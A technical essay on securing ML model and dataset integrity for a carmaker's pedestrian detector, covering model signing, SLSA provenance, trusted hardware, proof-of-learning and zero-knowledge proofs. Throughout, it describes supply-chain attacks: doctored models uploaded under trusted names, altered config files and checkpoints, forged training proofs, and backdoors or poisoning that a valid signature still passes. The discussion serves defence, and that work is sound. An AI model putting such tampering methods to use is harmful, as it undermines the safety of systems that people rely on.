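There is good reason not to name algorithms in such texts. A standard can take a long time to write, as ED-324 has, and a rule that named SHA-1 twenty years ago would now be outdated. A rule could instead describe the threat, by requiring developers to detect any change to an approved dataset, even one made by someone who can write to the archive. An ordinary CRC stored beside the data would not meet that requirement, which would still make sense after SHA-256 is obsolete. EASA's objectives come close to requiring this but do not.

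| Text | Legal status | Data traceability | Data integrity | Configuration control | Named cryptographic means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary specification | Safety requirements trace to vehicle needs or causes of failure (BSI example) | Dataset verification and maintenance (headings in the preview) | Through ISO 26262 | None in the public preview |
| UL 4600, third edition | Voluntary standard | Developer argues it in the safety case | Developer argues it in the safety case | Developer argues it in the safety case | None prescribed; developer chooses |
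| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects | From origin through every operation, with reproducible steps | Applicant specifies mechanisms against corruption; poisoning comes under security | Data, datasets and tools are configuration items | None in the objectives above |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal as of September 2026 | No detail in EASA's summary | Response to the AI Act, which covers manipulation of training data | Part of AI assurance in EASA's 2026 overview | None in EASA's summary |
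| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft | From operating conditions to dataset to model | Data quality requirements; information security out of scope | No detail in the 2025 slides | None in the 2025 slides |

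## The case for signing model files as software is signed

The rules for cars and aircraft leave the choice of mechanism to the developer, and the software industry already uses signing. Phones and laptops routinely check a signature before installing a program. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* names three large software collections, Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, that adopted Sigstore's signed attestations between May 2024 and January 2025. Google, the chip maker NVIDIA, CoSAI and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that develops security tools for free software, want model makers to sign their models in the same way.

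Their argument starts from how models are distributed. Google (2025) describes one team training a large general model, a second adapting it to a task, and a third building it into a product. The teams often belong to different companies and pass the model along through hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Suppose the carmaker bases its next detector, PD-5.0, on a general object detector that a university laboratory has put on a public hub. Neither the laboratory nor the carmaker runs the hub, where a dishonest employee or an outside attacker could replace the file. A stranger could also upload a doctored copy under the same model name. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF group on AI and works at OpenAI, says that researchers have put malicious models on Hugging Face under the name of Meta's Llama to show that a name does not prove where a model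 came from.

The carmaker could not find such a change by reading the weights, because it can tell very little about what a network will do from millions of numbers. Proponents of signing want the laboratory to sign the model as soon as training ends, and the carmaker to check the signature before using the model. Neither then has to trust the hub. CoSAI describes the risk of a distributor altering the model as "completely eliminated". That is fair if the carmaker checks the signature and knows whose to expect. But the hub could still hand out an old version after the laboratory had published a corrected one, and the old signature would pass.

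### From a 2023 proposal to version 1.1.1

In October 2023, Google proposed treating a training run like a software build, with the training data as one of its inputs, and signing the resulting model with Sigstore. One of its examples was PoisonGPT, a language model that researchers had modified to repeat a falsehood and uploaded under a near-copy of the real developer's name. Google argued that if models were signed, such a model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to its signer.

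OpenSSF released version 1.0 of model-signing, a program for signing model files, on 4 April 2025. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published the file format separately in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, so programmers who work in Go, C++ or Rust can write compatible tools. Version 1.0 had already caused compatibility trouble by dropping a test format that some early users had adopted, and version 1.0.1 had to restore support for checking their signatures. CoSAI's paper, announced that November in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), recommends the OMS format.

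Version 1.1.1 came out on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest in July 2026, when Maruseac said that 1.2 would follow soon and that the group was planning a version 2. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the package "Alpha", and IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide to checking the company's Granite models, calls model signing an experimental feature. An assessor of safety-critical products would want to know about this status before relying on model signing.

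### Signing a model step by step

Suppose the laboratory's model is a folder of four files:

```
weights.safetensors    the weights
config.json            number and size of the layers
preprocess.json        how to crop and scale each image
postprocess.json       how confident the model must be to report an object
```

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how the program turns this folder into a signed model:

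1. The program computes a digest of each file, for example with SHA-256. It can also split a very large file into pieces and hash them separately.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of every file's path and digest, as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about software. A statement has a subject, which is the thing the claim is about, and a predicate, which holds the claim itself. A label gives the type of predicate, here a model signature.
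3. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in a DSSE envelope. DSSE stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, and its purpose is to keep the two in one file.
4. It wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds whatever a stranger needs for checking the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

The result is a small file, called `model.sig` by default, which the laboratory uploads with the other four. It is a detached signature, meaning that it is stored beside the model and doesn't change the model's own files. CoSAI prefers this because a signature inside the model would need a separate design for every model format, and new formats keep appearing. CoSAI also considered richer formats for the manifest, including one for software inventories and one for container images, but found that they did more than was needed.

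### Checking the signature

The carmaker's copy of the program first checks the signature on the statement. It then computes digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the signed list. The check fails if there is any difference.

The carmaker also has to tell the program whose signature it expects. Anyone can produce a valid signature, including the stranger who uploaded the doctored copy, so a valid signature from an unknown signer offers no protection. Sigstore's documentation says there are no sensible defaults for this setting. CoSAI says a company should have a written policy on which signers it accepts, and should check the signer against that policy before checking the files. The policy can include other rules, such as a ban on models in pickle, a Python format whose files can run hidden code when opened.

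The expected identity or key has to come from a different source than the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows how easy this is to overlook. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the worked example is DashCamNet, an object detector for dashcam video. The instructions have users download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, all from NVIDIA's own servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. A carmaker that had kept a copy of the certificate from a year earlier would notice the change.

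The checking program can also be at fault. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, when a check failed in version 1.0 of the command-line tool, the tool also printed that the check had passed and returned the code for success. People reading the screen might have noticed the contradiction, but an automated pipeline that looked only at the code would have accepted any altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A simple precaution would be to keep a deliberately damaged model and confirm, after every update of the tool, that the check rejects it. NVIDIA also advises users to check the digest of the tool itself before they install it.

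### The files around the weights

Signing only the weights would leave the laboratory's other three files open to tampering. Suppose someone edits `postprocess.json` to raise the confidence the model needs before it reports a person from 50% to 90%. The weights still have the right digest, but the detector now fails to report many pedestrians. Language models depend on similar files. A tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model reads, and a template adds standard wording around each user's message. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the output of fifteen AI systems by altering unprotected templates and configuration files without changing the weights.

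The manifest deals with this by covering the whole folder. Red Hat demonstrates it by signing an IBM language model's folder, deleting `config.json` and rerunning the check, which then fails.

A separate signature for each file would be weaker. If the laboratory had signed two releases this way, someone could combine the newer weights with the older confidence setting, which nobody had tested together, and every signature would still be valid. One hash over the entire folder would prevent this too, but users who needed only some of the files would have to download them all to check it. CoSAI gives the example of a hub that offers the same weights in several formats, where a manifest lets users check only the format they want. Red Hat also objects that a single signature over everything has to be redone after every small edit. This is a poor argument for the manifest, which also needs a new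 signature whenever a file changes, although the digests of the unchanged files can be reused.

A manifest protects only the files it lists, and the program has several settings that shorten the list or relax the comparison. By default, the program skips the files that Git uses for version control, and the signer can exclude others. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer excluded, and the check can skip them automatically. Another option accepts a folder containing files the signer never listed. This is convenient when a user has added notes, but dangerous if the program that loads the model reads any settings file it finds in the folder, because an attacker could add one and the check would still pass. For a safety-related model, it would be better to reject unlisted files or to copy only the listed files to an empty folder before loading.

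The manifest also doesn't cover code kept elsewhere. If the carmaker's camera software crops the images before the detector sees them, that code must be signed separately and included in the baseline.

### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

The OMS format allows several ways of signing, so that companies can keep the keys and procedures they already have.

| Method | What the signer needs | What the user must know beforehand | Main drawback |
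|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key | The matching public key | Nothing ties the key to a name |
| Self-signed certificate | A private key and a certificate signed with it | That certificate | The name is only the signer's word, and many companies discourage the method |
| Certificate from an authority | A private key and a chain of certificates | The authority's root certificate and the signer's name | A thief can use a stolen key until someone notices |
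| Keyless (Sigstore) | An account, or an automated job that can log in | The account's identity and its login provider | Depends on the login provider and on Sigstore's services |

Since version 1.1.0, signers can also keep the private key in a hardware device, where it is much harder to copy. This option accepts only 256-, 384- or 521-bit elliptic curves. The documentation's example for a bare key uses a 256-bit curve, a kind Valsorda suspects is now much weaker than cryptographers thought, so a carmaker should not simply copy the example.

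Google, OpenSSF and CoSAI all favour the keyless method. The name is slightly misleading, since there is a key, but it exists for only a few minutes. Suppose the laboratory signs from an automated job at the end of training:

1. The job proves its identity to a login provider. People can use Google, GitHub or Microsoft accounts, and several services for automated jobs also work. The provider returns an OpenID Connect token, a signed note confirming who has logged in.
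2. The signing program makes a new pair of keys and sends the public key, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties this key to this identity for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
4. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof of inclusion, a short chain of digests like the one that linked part C of the dataset to its root.
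5. The program throws the private key away.

The laboratory has no long-lived key to guard. CoSAI cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of what can go wrong with the traditional approach.

The certificate will have expired by the time the carmaker checks the signature, perhaps a year later, so the carmaker relies on the log entry, or on a separate timestamp, as evidence that the laboratory signed during those ten minutes. The bundle contains the proof, so the check also works on a test bench with no internet connection. This is only secure if nobody can sign with the certificate after it expires. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw that let anyone with one stolen login token do so, which Sigstore fixed in November 2026.

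The log is most useful to the signer. The laboratory can watch it for entries under its own identity, and if it released one model in May but finds two signatures, either someone has stolen its login or a colleague has signed a model outside the normal process. A rogue insider can still release a model in the company's name, but doing so leaves a public trace, which helps only if someone is looking. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the protection when it says that this monitoring stops such releases. If an insider swaps the weights just before the normal signing job, the log contains the one expected entry, and the laboratory would discover the swap only by comparing the signed digest with one it had recorded during training.

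Google similarly claims that the public log rules out split-view attacks, in which a supplier gives one customer a different file from the one everyone else gets. But the laboratory could sign two versions, log both and send the second only to the carmaker, whose check would succeed. People could discover this by comparing the log's entries.

A public log also lets competitors see who signed something and when. A carmaker that doesn't want this can run a private copy of Sigstore, which version 1.1.0 supports. But after an accident, an investigator would have to ask whether the carmaker's log was complete.

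### CoSAI's claims and maturity levels

The format can hold more than a list of digests. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its properties, such as a test score. The first two are familiar from ordinary software. CoSAI adds the third because users can learn so little about a model from its files.

In CoSAI's claimant model, users choose whose claims to accept. For PD-5.0, the laboratory could vouch for the files, the carmaker for the training it added, and an independent testing company for the miss rate. No central authority has to approve any of them. To hide their involvement, attackers would have to compromise more than one party, such as the system that produced the model and the one that issued the certificates.

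This is a sensible way to organise trust among many companies, but CoSAI sometimes expects too much from it. It says that consumers can believe a claim once its signature is valid, although the signer may be wrong. It also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. That seems unlikely for a car, because if the detector misses a child, a valid signature helps prove that the carmaker supplied those weights.

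CoSAI expects companies to adopt signing in three stages, which it calls maturity levels. For the pedestrian detector they might look like this:

- Level 1, basic artifact integrity: the carmaker signs the finished folder, and anyone can check who signed it and that the files are unchanged.
- Level 2, signature chaining and lineage: the signed record for PD-5.0 also names the digest of the laboratory's model, so an engineer who learns of a fault in that model can find every detector built from it.
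- Level 3, structured attestations and policy: signed records in a standard form describe the training data and test results, and the carmaker's release system automatically refuses a model if a required record is missing.

Such a chain is only as complete as its suppliers make it. If the laboratory is at level 1, the carmaker can name the laboratory's model but cannot trace what went into it. CoSAI accepts that companies will have to work with such gaps for some time. Its members have since begun work on a more detailed version of the levels, according to an OpenSSF working group's report, *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026).

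The OMS format does not yet suit the higher levels well. A signature file holds one predicate, so a model that has gone through many steps could end up with a few files of weights and dozens of attestations. Maruseac told OpenSSF that the group wants to put them all in one file, possibly with one signed claim per line, but that somebody could then delete a line. The model signature could prevent this by covering the other claims as well. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, project contributor ralphbean argues against this because adding a security scan after release would then invalidate the original signature. He recommends that users instead write policies that require particular claims from particular signers.

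This works for favorable results: if the carmaker's policy requires a passed test and someone deletes the record of it, the release system will reject the model. But a policy cannot require a warning that may not exist. If the testing company later adds a signed claim that the detector performs badly at night, someone could delete that claim and no check would fail. The carmaker needs another channel for warnings, such as the problem reports it already uses.

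The proponents also want to sign datasets. Maruseac expects this to need little new code, because the program treats a model as a folder of files, and a dataset is also a folder of files. But for the carmaker's 2 million images, the digests alone would take up 128 MB in hexadecimal, and anyone checking a single image would need the whole list. A Merkle tree would remove that need.

### What signing leaves uncovered

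CoSAI places safety, fairness and explainability outside its scope, and tells producers to test and document their models as well as signing them. Google's claim that every user can trust a signed model depends on nobody having compromised the systems that trained it. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so its signature gives no protection against changes during those steps. Signing at the end of training, as CoSAI recommends, would leave fewer steps unprotected, but it still wouldn't protect against changes during training.

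Maruseac describes how an intern sabotaged a colleague's work by altering a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. The training program later restarted from the altered copy and produced a less accurate model. If the program had signed that model as soon as training ended, the signature would still have been valid. Google acknowledged this kind of problem in its 2023 proposal and suggested combining signatures with SLSA, a specification for signed records of how an artifact was built.

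## The case for proving how a model was made

Sabotage like the intern's is one reason some people want evidence of which data went into a model's training, which code ran, and whether anyone interfered.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a 2024 Google paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, also gives a more everyday reason for keeping records. Suppose the carmaker learns that one release of a mathematics library miscalculates on one type of graphics processor (GPU). Good records let it list within minutes every detector trained with that release, instead of having to ask around or retrain everything. Records are useful here even without an attack, and this is probably what the carmaker would use them for most often.

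The available methods differ in how much they rely on the trainer's honesty, and written records rely on it most. The trainer might be the carmaker's own team, a supplier, the university laboratory or a cloud company that rents out GPUs.

### SLSA's build levels

The best-known scheme for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Google developed it from its internal controls and gave it to OpenSSF. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's build track grades how hard it would be to falsify the record of how an artifact was made.

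| Level | What it requires | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | There is no record to forge |
| L1 | A record of who built the artifact, by what process and from what main input | Edit a file, since the record may be unsigned |
| L2 | A hosted build platform writes and signs the record | Mount a deliberate attack, which may still be easy |
| L3 | A hardened platform keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Exploit a weakness that is beyond most attackers |

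At L1, the detector's training script could write the record itself. The record would then show if an engineer had trained on last month's labels by mistake, but a dishonest engineer could falsify it. At L2, the software that manages the training cluster writes and signs the record. At L3, engineers can put any code they like in the training script, but the script cannot reach the signing key.

SLSA does not address companies that set out to produce something malicious, although it can limit what an insider does at an honest one. Each level also applies only to a single build, so PD-5.0 could reach L3 even if the laboratory had kept no record of how it trained the base model.

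Version 1.2 adds a source track, which grades how carefully a company reviews and protects its source code. When it came out, the project was still developing tracks for dependencies and build environments.

### A provenance record for PD-5.0

If the carmaker trains the laboratory's model further on its own 2 million images, the record in SLSA's format, which is a type of in-toto statement, might contain the following (simplified, with shortened digests):

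```
subject               weights.safetensors     SHA-256 91c4...
buildType             train-detector, version 3
externalParameters    settings file: pd5.yaml
internalParameters    64 GPUs, driver version 580
resolvedDependencies  training images         root hash 5be0...
                      laboratory's model      SHA-256 a77d...
                      code and pd5.yaml       Git commit 3f19...
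                      libraries               SHA-256 c2e8...
builder.id            carmaker's training cluster, hardened mode
metadata              run 8812, 3 March 09:00 to 6 March 17:30
byproducts            training log            SHA-256 0d46...
```

The subject is the file the run produced, and the build type refers to written instructions for starting such a run. The external parameters are the settings the engineer chose. SLSA treats these as untrusted, so the person checking must compare them with the values they expected. At L3 the list of parameters must be complete, so that an outsider can't influence the build in any other way. SLSA also recommends keeping the list short by moving settings into a file under version control. Here the learning rate and the number of passes over the data are in `pd5.yaml`, and the Git commit fixes all the settings in that file.

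The platform sets the internal parameters, which nobody needs to check because anyone who accepts the record already trusts the platform. The `builder.id` field represents everything and everyone a reader must trust to accept the record, including the hardware and the people who run it.

Before release, the carmaker's system can check that its own cluster signed the record, that the root hash matches the approved dataset and that the code passed review. SLSA requires consumers to accept only specific signer-builder pairs, so a valid signature from another team's cluster would not be enough.

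The list of dependencies is the weak point, because even at L3 SLSA requires only a "best effort" at completeness. This may be tolerable for an ordinary program, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. If the training script fetched a second folder of images halfway through, a valid L3 record might omit it. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required a complete list, no unlisted inputs and a build that others could repeat exactly. These requirements may return in a future L4. Until then, the carmaker would have to write them into its own policy.

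### A build that takes three days

Google was already adopting SLSA for its own models in 2024, and Chaudhuri and colleagues found that high SLSA levels were particularly hard to reach. A software build normally follows a script from start to finish and is cheap to restart, whereas training is often a series of improvised steps on several systems. Because training is expensive, many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a run already in progress. A record of what an engineer requested at the start might therefore not describe what the GPUs were doing two days later.

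If the run crashes on the second night and resumes from a checkpoint, that checkpoint becomes an input that someone may have altered. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint when a long job runs on shared machines, though their signing library leaves this off by default because large checkpoints take time to hash. The detector is too small for hashing time to matter. A checkpoint that includes the optimiser's working values might take up 300 MB, which an ordinary processor could hash in a second or two at the speed Gan and Ghodsi reported.

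L3 also requires the program that writes the record to run beyond the control of whoever started the job. Software companies do this by isolating each build in a sandbox, but specialised training hardware is harder to isolate. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that L3 would need purpose-built training platforms with GPU support. They describe several ways to collect the record:

- The libraries that load data and save checkpoints can log what they do. This misses any file that the script reads in some other way.
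- The storage system's own logs cover every file access, but it is often hard to work out which dataset or model a low-level entry refers to.
- A sandbox can block everything except a declared list of inputs and outputs. This gives the most reliable record but works only if every team has to use it.

The sandbox looks like the right choice for the carmaker. Google has to persuade thousands of engineers with very different projects, whereas the carmaker has one detector team and a safety standard that already requires formal control of changes.

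### Bills of materials and other formats

Several other formats record some of the same information:

- CycloneDX ML-BOM is a bill of materials for machine learning, meaning a list of a model's components, as Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe it. Chaudhuri and colleagues thought that SLSA records could hold the same supply-chain information, but said they might change their minds.
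- SPDX is a widely used format for software bills of materials. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker could change the digests in them.
- C2PA, a coalition better known for labelling photographs and video, proposes using its signed "Content Credentials" for datasets and models too. A model's credential can name its training data, and a checkpoint's credential can name the previous checkpoint.
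- Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each output of the model. This is one author's draft, submitted to the internet standards body IETF and due to expire on 2 October 2026. It relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, which would be a poor choice if Valsorda is right about those curves.

In Sharif's example, the signed record for a dataset lists the number of poisoned documents found in screening as 0. A reader can be sure the trainer wrote that number, but can't tell from the record how carefully anyone screened the documents.

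A more detailed record still depends on the trainer. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that starts with the root hash of the dataset and a commitment to the initial weights. After each step or chosen checkpoint, the trainer adds the identifiers of the data used and a commitment to the new weights. Anyone can later check that the ledger has not been altered. But a trainer could enter commitments to weights obtained in some other way, and the paper acknowledges that its checks do not prove the training was done correctly.

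### Hardware that vouches for the run

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the people who administer it. Someone far away can find out what is running inside through remote attestation. In outline:

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads it into the protected area.
2. The processor signs that digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
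3. The person checking verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the digest with the one they expected.

If both checks succeed, a genuine chip loaded that exact program. A carmaker that rents GPUs could then rely on the record without trusting the cloud company's staff, but it would have to trust the chip maker.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a system of this kind at Intel Labs. A small program runs beside the training job and hashes all its inputs and outputs. The training code runs in a protected area created by Intel's TDX technology. When the job ends, the program signs a record with a key generated inside that area and sends it to a transparency log, which the team built by extending Sigstore's. Each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the weights back through the training data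 to the raw images.

Suppose the carmaker prepares its labels on rented machines, and a cloud employee changes some labels before training starts. The labels no longer match their recorded digest, so the training stage can reject them. If the employee changes the training program instead, the chip reports a different digest for the program.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the language model BERT and a second model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mainly because of the time spent writing the records. They call these results preliminary, and neither model was trained from scratch, but the overhead still looks acceptable. They also cite a study by Chrapek and colleagues, who fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in Intel's protected areas with less than 10% overhead.

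The bigger problem is that TDX protects the main processor, while GPUs do most of the arithmetic in training. Spoczynski and colleagues protected data moving between the two but said that attesting GPUs remained difficult. A record could therefore give good evidence about the program that sent work to the GPU but much less about the GPU itself.

Later that year, Spoczynski and Melara moved the hashing onto the GPU in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), so that nobody could swap a model between the check and its use. Their framework still had no hardware attestation, which depends on TDX Connect, an Intel extension that brings GPUs into the protected area. Other designs rely on the hardware being ready. Sharif's draft has a field for evidence from an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. Another draft, the IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), would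 put claims about a model's weights and training data into a standard attestation token.

Atlas does not try to stop physical attacks on the machines or side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from clues such as timing. That is reasonable if the carmaker is worried about a few people at a cloud company, but less so if a regulator is worried about the carmaker, which may own the machines and can open them up.

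### Repeating part of the training

An auditor who does not want to rely on the trainer or the chip can repeat some of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces this approach to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. The auditor picks some intervals between checkpoints, usually those in which the weights changed most, and repeats the training steps. If the result is close enough to the next recorded checkpoint, the auditor accepts that interval.

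The auditor can't demand an exact match because computers round numbers as they go, so the order of a calculation affects the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs add up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that differs between types of GPU, and the small differences grow over a long training run.

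Attackers can exploit the tolerance. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that someone who had only the final weights and the dataset could invent a set of intermediate checkpoints, then adjust training examples slightly until a training step from each invented checkpoint landed near the next one. This took much less computation than honest training. A year later, Fang and colleagues found forgeries that needed even less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. They argued that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how networks learn.

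The carmaker could block Zhang's method by publishing the root hash of its dataset before training, because the adjusted images would not match it. But a forger could also place the false checkpoints so close together that the tolerance covers any step between them.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud asked a narrower question in 2023: which data produced a given set of weights? One of their proof-of-training-data tests relies on a model doing unusually well, for a short time, on examples it has just seen. An auditor can look for that effect in the checkpoints and compare it with the declared order of the data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that the test is poor at detecting added data, because the declared images would still leave their traces if an insider slipped 1,000 doctored ones in among them.

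#### Removing the rounding differences

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh instead made the repeat exact. The trainer calculates with more digits than the result needs and rounds after each operation, which usually removes the small differences between machines. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs might round it differently. The trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The researchers used this method to repeat training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU for ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Because the repeat is exact, the auditor can compare digests and doesn't have to allow a tolerance that a forger could exploit.

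*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) notes the main limitation of exact repetition, which is that somebody has to be able to run the training again. Almost nobody can do this for the largest language models. The detector has only 25 million weights, about as many as ResNet-50, so an independent laboratory could probably afford to train it again. Exact repetition therefore seems better suited to many safety-critical products than to the large models that most of this research addresses. The carmaker would have to show the laboratory its data, but safety assessors already see confidential material.

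The second run also has to be independent. SLSA warns that if everyone who repeats a build uses the same vulnerable software, one attack can compromise them all. If someone had tampered with the carmaker's package of libraries and the laboratory used it too, both runs would produce the same bad weights.

#### Checking a few steps at random

Liu and Sharma designed their system to avoid a full second training run. At every training step, the trainer's machine adds an entry to a signed chain. Each entry contains a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The first fingerprint must match the last one in the previous entry, so the trainer cannot change the weights between steps without being noticed. The system then replays a random selection of steps in full.

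If a verifier replays each training step with a probability of 1%, a run with 500 false steps has a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of going undetected, while a run with a single false step has a 99% chance. One false step could be enough to replace the weights altogether, so anyone worried about that attack would need to replay a much larger share of the steps.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The fast version relies on a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own machine, and is secure only if the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate that program. This is a much weaker basis for security than a hash function, which stays secure even though everyone can read how it works.

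The signed chain can also show that a particular example was not used in training, if the auditor can see the training data. The carmaker could use this to check a suspicion that some of its 100,000 test images were used in training. Random cropping would complicate the search, because the bytes that reach the network would differ from those in the stored image.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

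A supplier may refuse to show anyone its data or weights, but a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The trainer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model, which work like digests that also hide their contents. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this idea to decision trees and requires three things of a proof: an honest trainer can always produce a valid one, nobody can produce one without having a dataset and a model that the stated algorithm derives from it, and it reveals nothing beyond the commitments.

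For a neural network, the proof has to cover the arithmetic of every training step, including calculating the errors and updating the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the trainer can combine the proofs of each step into a single certificate for the whole run. It describes fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model as the natural place to start.

Proving how a model was trained has become faster since the first attempts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits Garg and colleagues with defining the problem, and their 2023 system handled only very simple models. In 2024, Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image network, according to Liang and colleagues. If the detector's training took 300,000 steps, proving them one after another at that speed would take more than eight years. Liu and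 Sharma cite a faster system by Sun and colleagues, which takes less than a second per step for a network with 10 million weights. At one second each, 300,000 steps would take about three and a half days.

Liu and Sharma consider even this too slow to be practical. That is fair for language models with billions of weights, but less clear for the carmaker's detector, which has only two and a half times as many weights as the network in that test. However, the arithmetic in an image network can grow much faster than its number of weights, so the proof for the detector could take more than two and a half times as long.

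Liang and colleagues make the proof much cheaper by leaving out the training steps altogether. Their method works as follows:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and what result would be acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the weights and can no longer change them.
3. The auditor chooses the test examples.
4. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the result and proves that it is correct.

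Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. For 13 billion weights, it took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times include only the operations the prototype covers. The proof contains no evidence of how the model was trained, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training.

That may be an advantage for a safety case. An independent test house could wait until PD-5.0 was frozen, choose images from a private collection and learn the detector's miss rate without seeing its weights. Someone would first have to adapt the method to image networks. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so the carmaker would have to show how that copy relates to the file in the car.

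ZkAudit, another system in the *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* survey, has the trainer prove that the committed model came from the committed dataset, and lets auditors later request further calculations on either one. A carmaker buying a detector could ask how many of the supplier's images are labelled as containing a wheelchair user. It would get a provably correct count of those labels without seeing any images, though any labelling errors would carry over into the count.

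### What a perfect proof leaves open

A flawless proof for PD-4.0 would show that the carmaker's 2 million images, their labels, the code and the random seeds produced the model's 25 million weights. It would be valid even though the labelling contractor left out some boxes, because the carmaker committed to the incomplete labels. It would also be valid if an error in the approved code had cropped out people at the edges of images.

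Some researchers acknowledge this limit. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes certificates of how well a model will handle new data, but excludes attacks in which the model's provider freely chooses or forges the dataset. Likewise, the carmaker example's proof would not rule out that someone poisoned the images before the carmaker computed the root hash.

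Unlike a signature on the finished file, evidence about training can support the safety case's claim that the engineers trained on the dataset they reviewed. An automatic record from the training cluster would catch most honest mistakes at very little cost. If the model came from a supplier with a reason to cut corners, the carmaker would have good grounds to ask for an independent repeat of the training.

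## The case that integrity says little about safety

A proof of training cannot reveal missing labels, and sceptics see the same limitation in every integrity check, because each one only compares an artifact at two moments. If the carmaker computes the dataset's root hash on 1 March and gets the same value on 1 June, it knows that the dataset has not changed, but not whether the data was good to begin with. Any fault present in March is still there in June, and correcting the labels would have made the check fail.

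Many security researchers who work on integrity tools accept that integrity is little evidence of safety. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a program that checks model files before loading them, and acknowledges that the program does not, for example, detect poisoned data or backdoored weights, or establish that a model is correct. (A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.) Gan and Ghodsi assume that signers are secure. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who plants a backdoor while compressing a model can still validly sign the result. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives a similar warning about tools that trace a model's origin: "Attribution is not a certificate of benign behavior."

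Safety engineers reach a similar position from experience with accidents. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, defines integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered". A hash can help only with "unaltered", because an incorrect nautical chart still matches its digest if nobody has changed it. The guidance also lists more than a dozen other properties that safety may depend on, such as completeness, timeliness and how well the data match the real world. According to SCSC, data errors or misuse of data have played a part in ships running aground and patients receiving too much radiation.

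C2PA is more optimistic. It recommends using a dataset's hash to verify that no poisoning attack has modified the data, and adds that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions". But the hash only reveals changes made after it was computed, so the predictions may still be unsafe because an attacker could have poisoned the data earlier or the data could be wrong.

### Seven problems and four defences

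The table below applies the argument to the pedestrian detector, assuming the carmaker knows which digest and signer to expect, checks them before using a file, and rejects any file that fails. "Prevented" means the check keeps the bad file out of use. "Detected" means a comparison can expose the problem, perhaps after the damage is done. "Traceable" means no check fails, but the records help once someone has found the problem another way.

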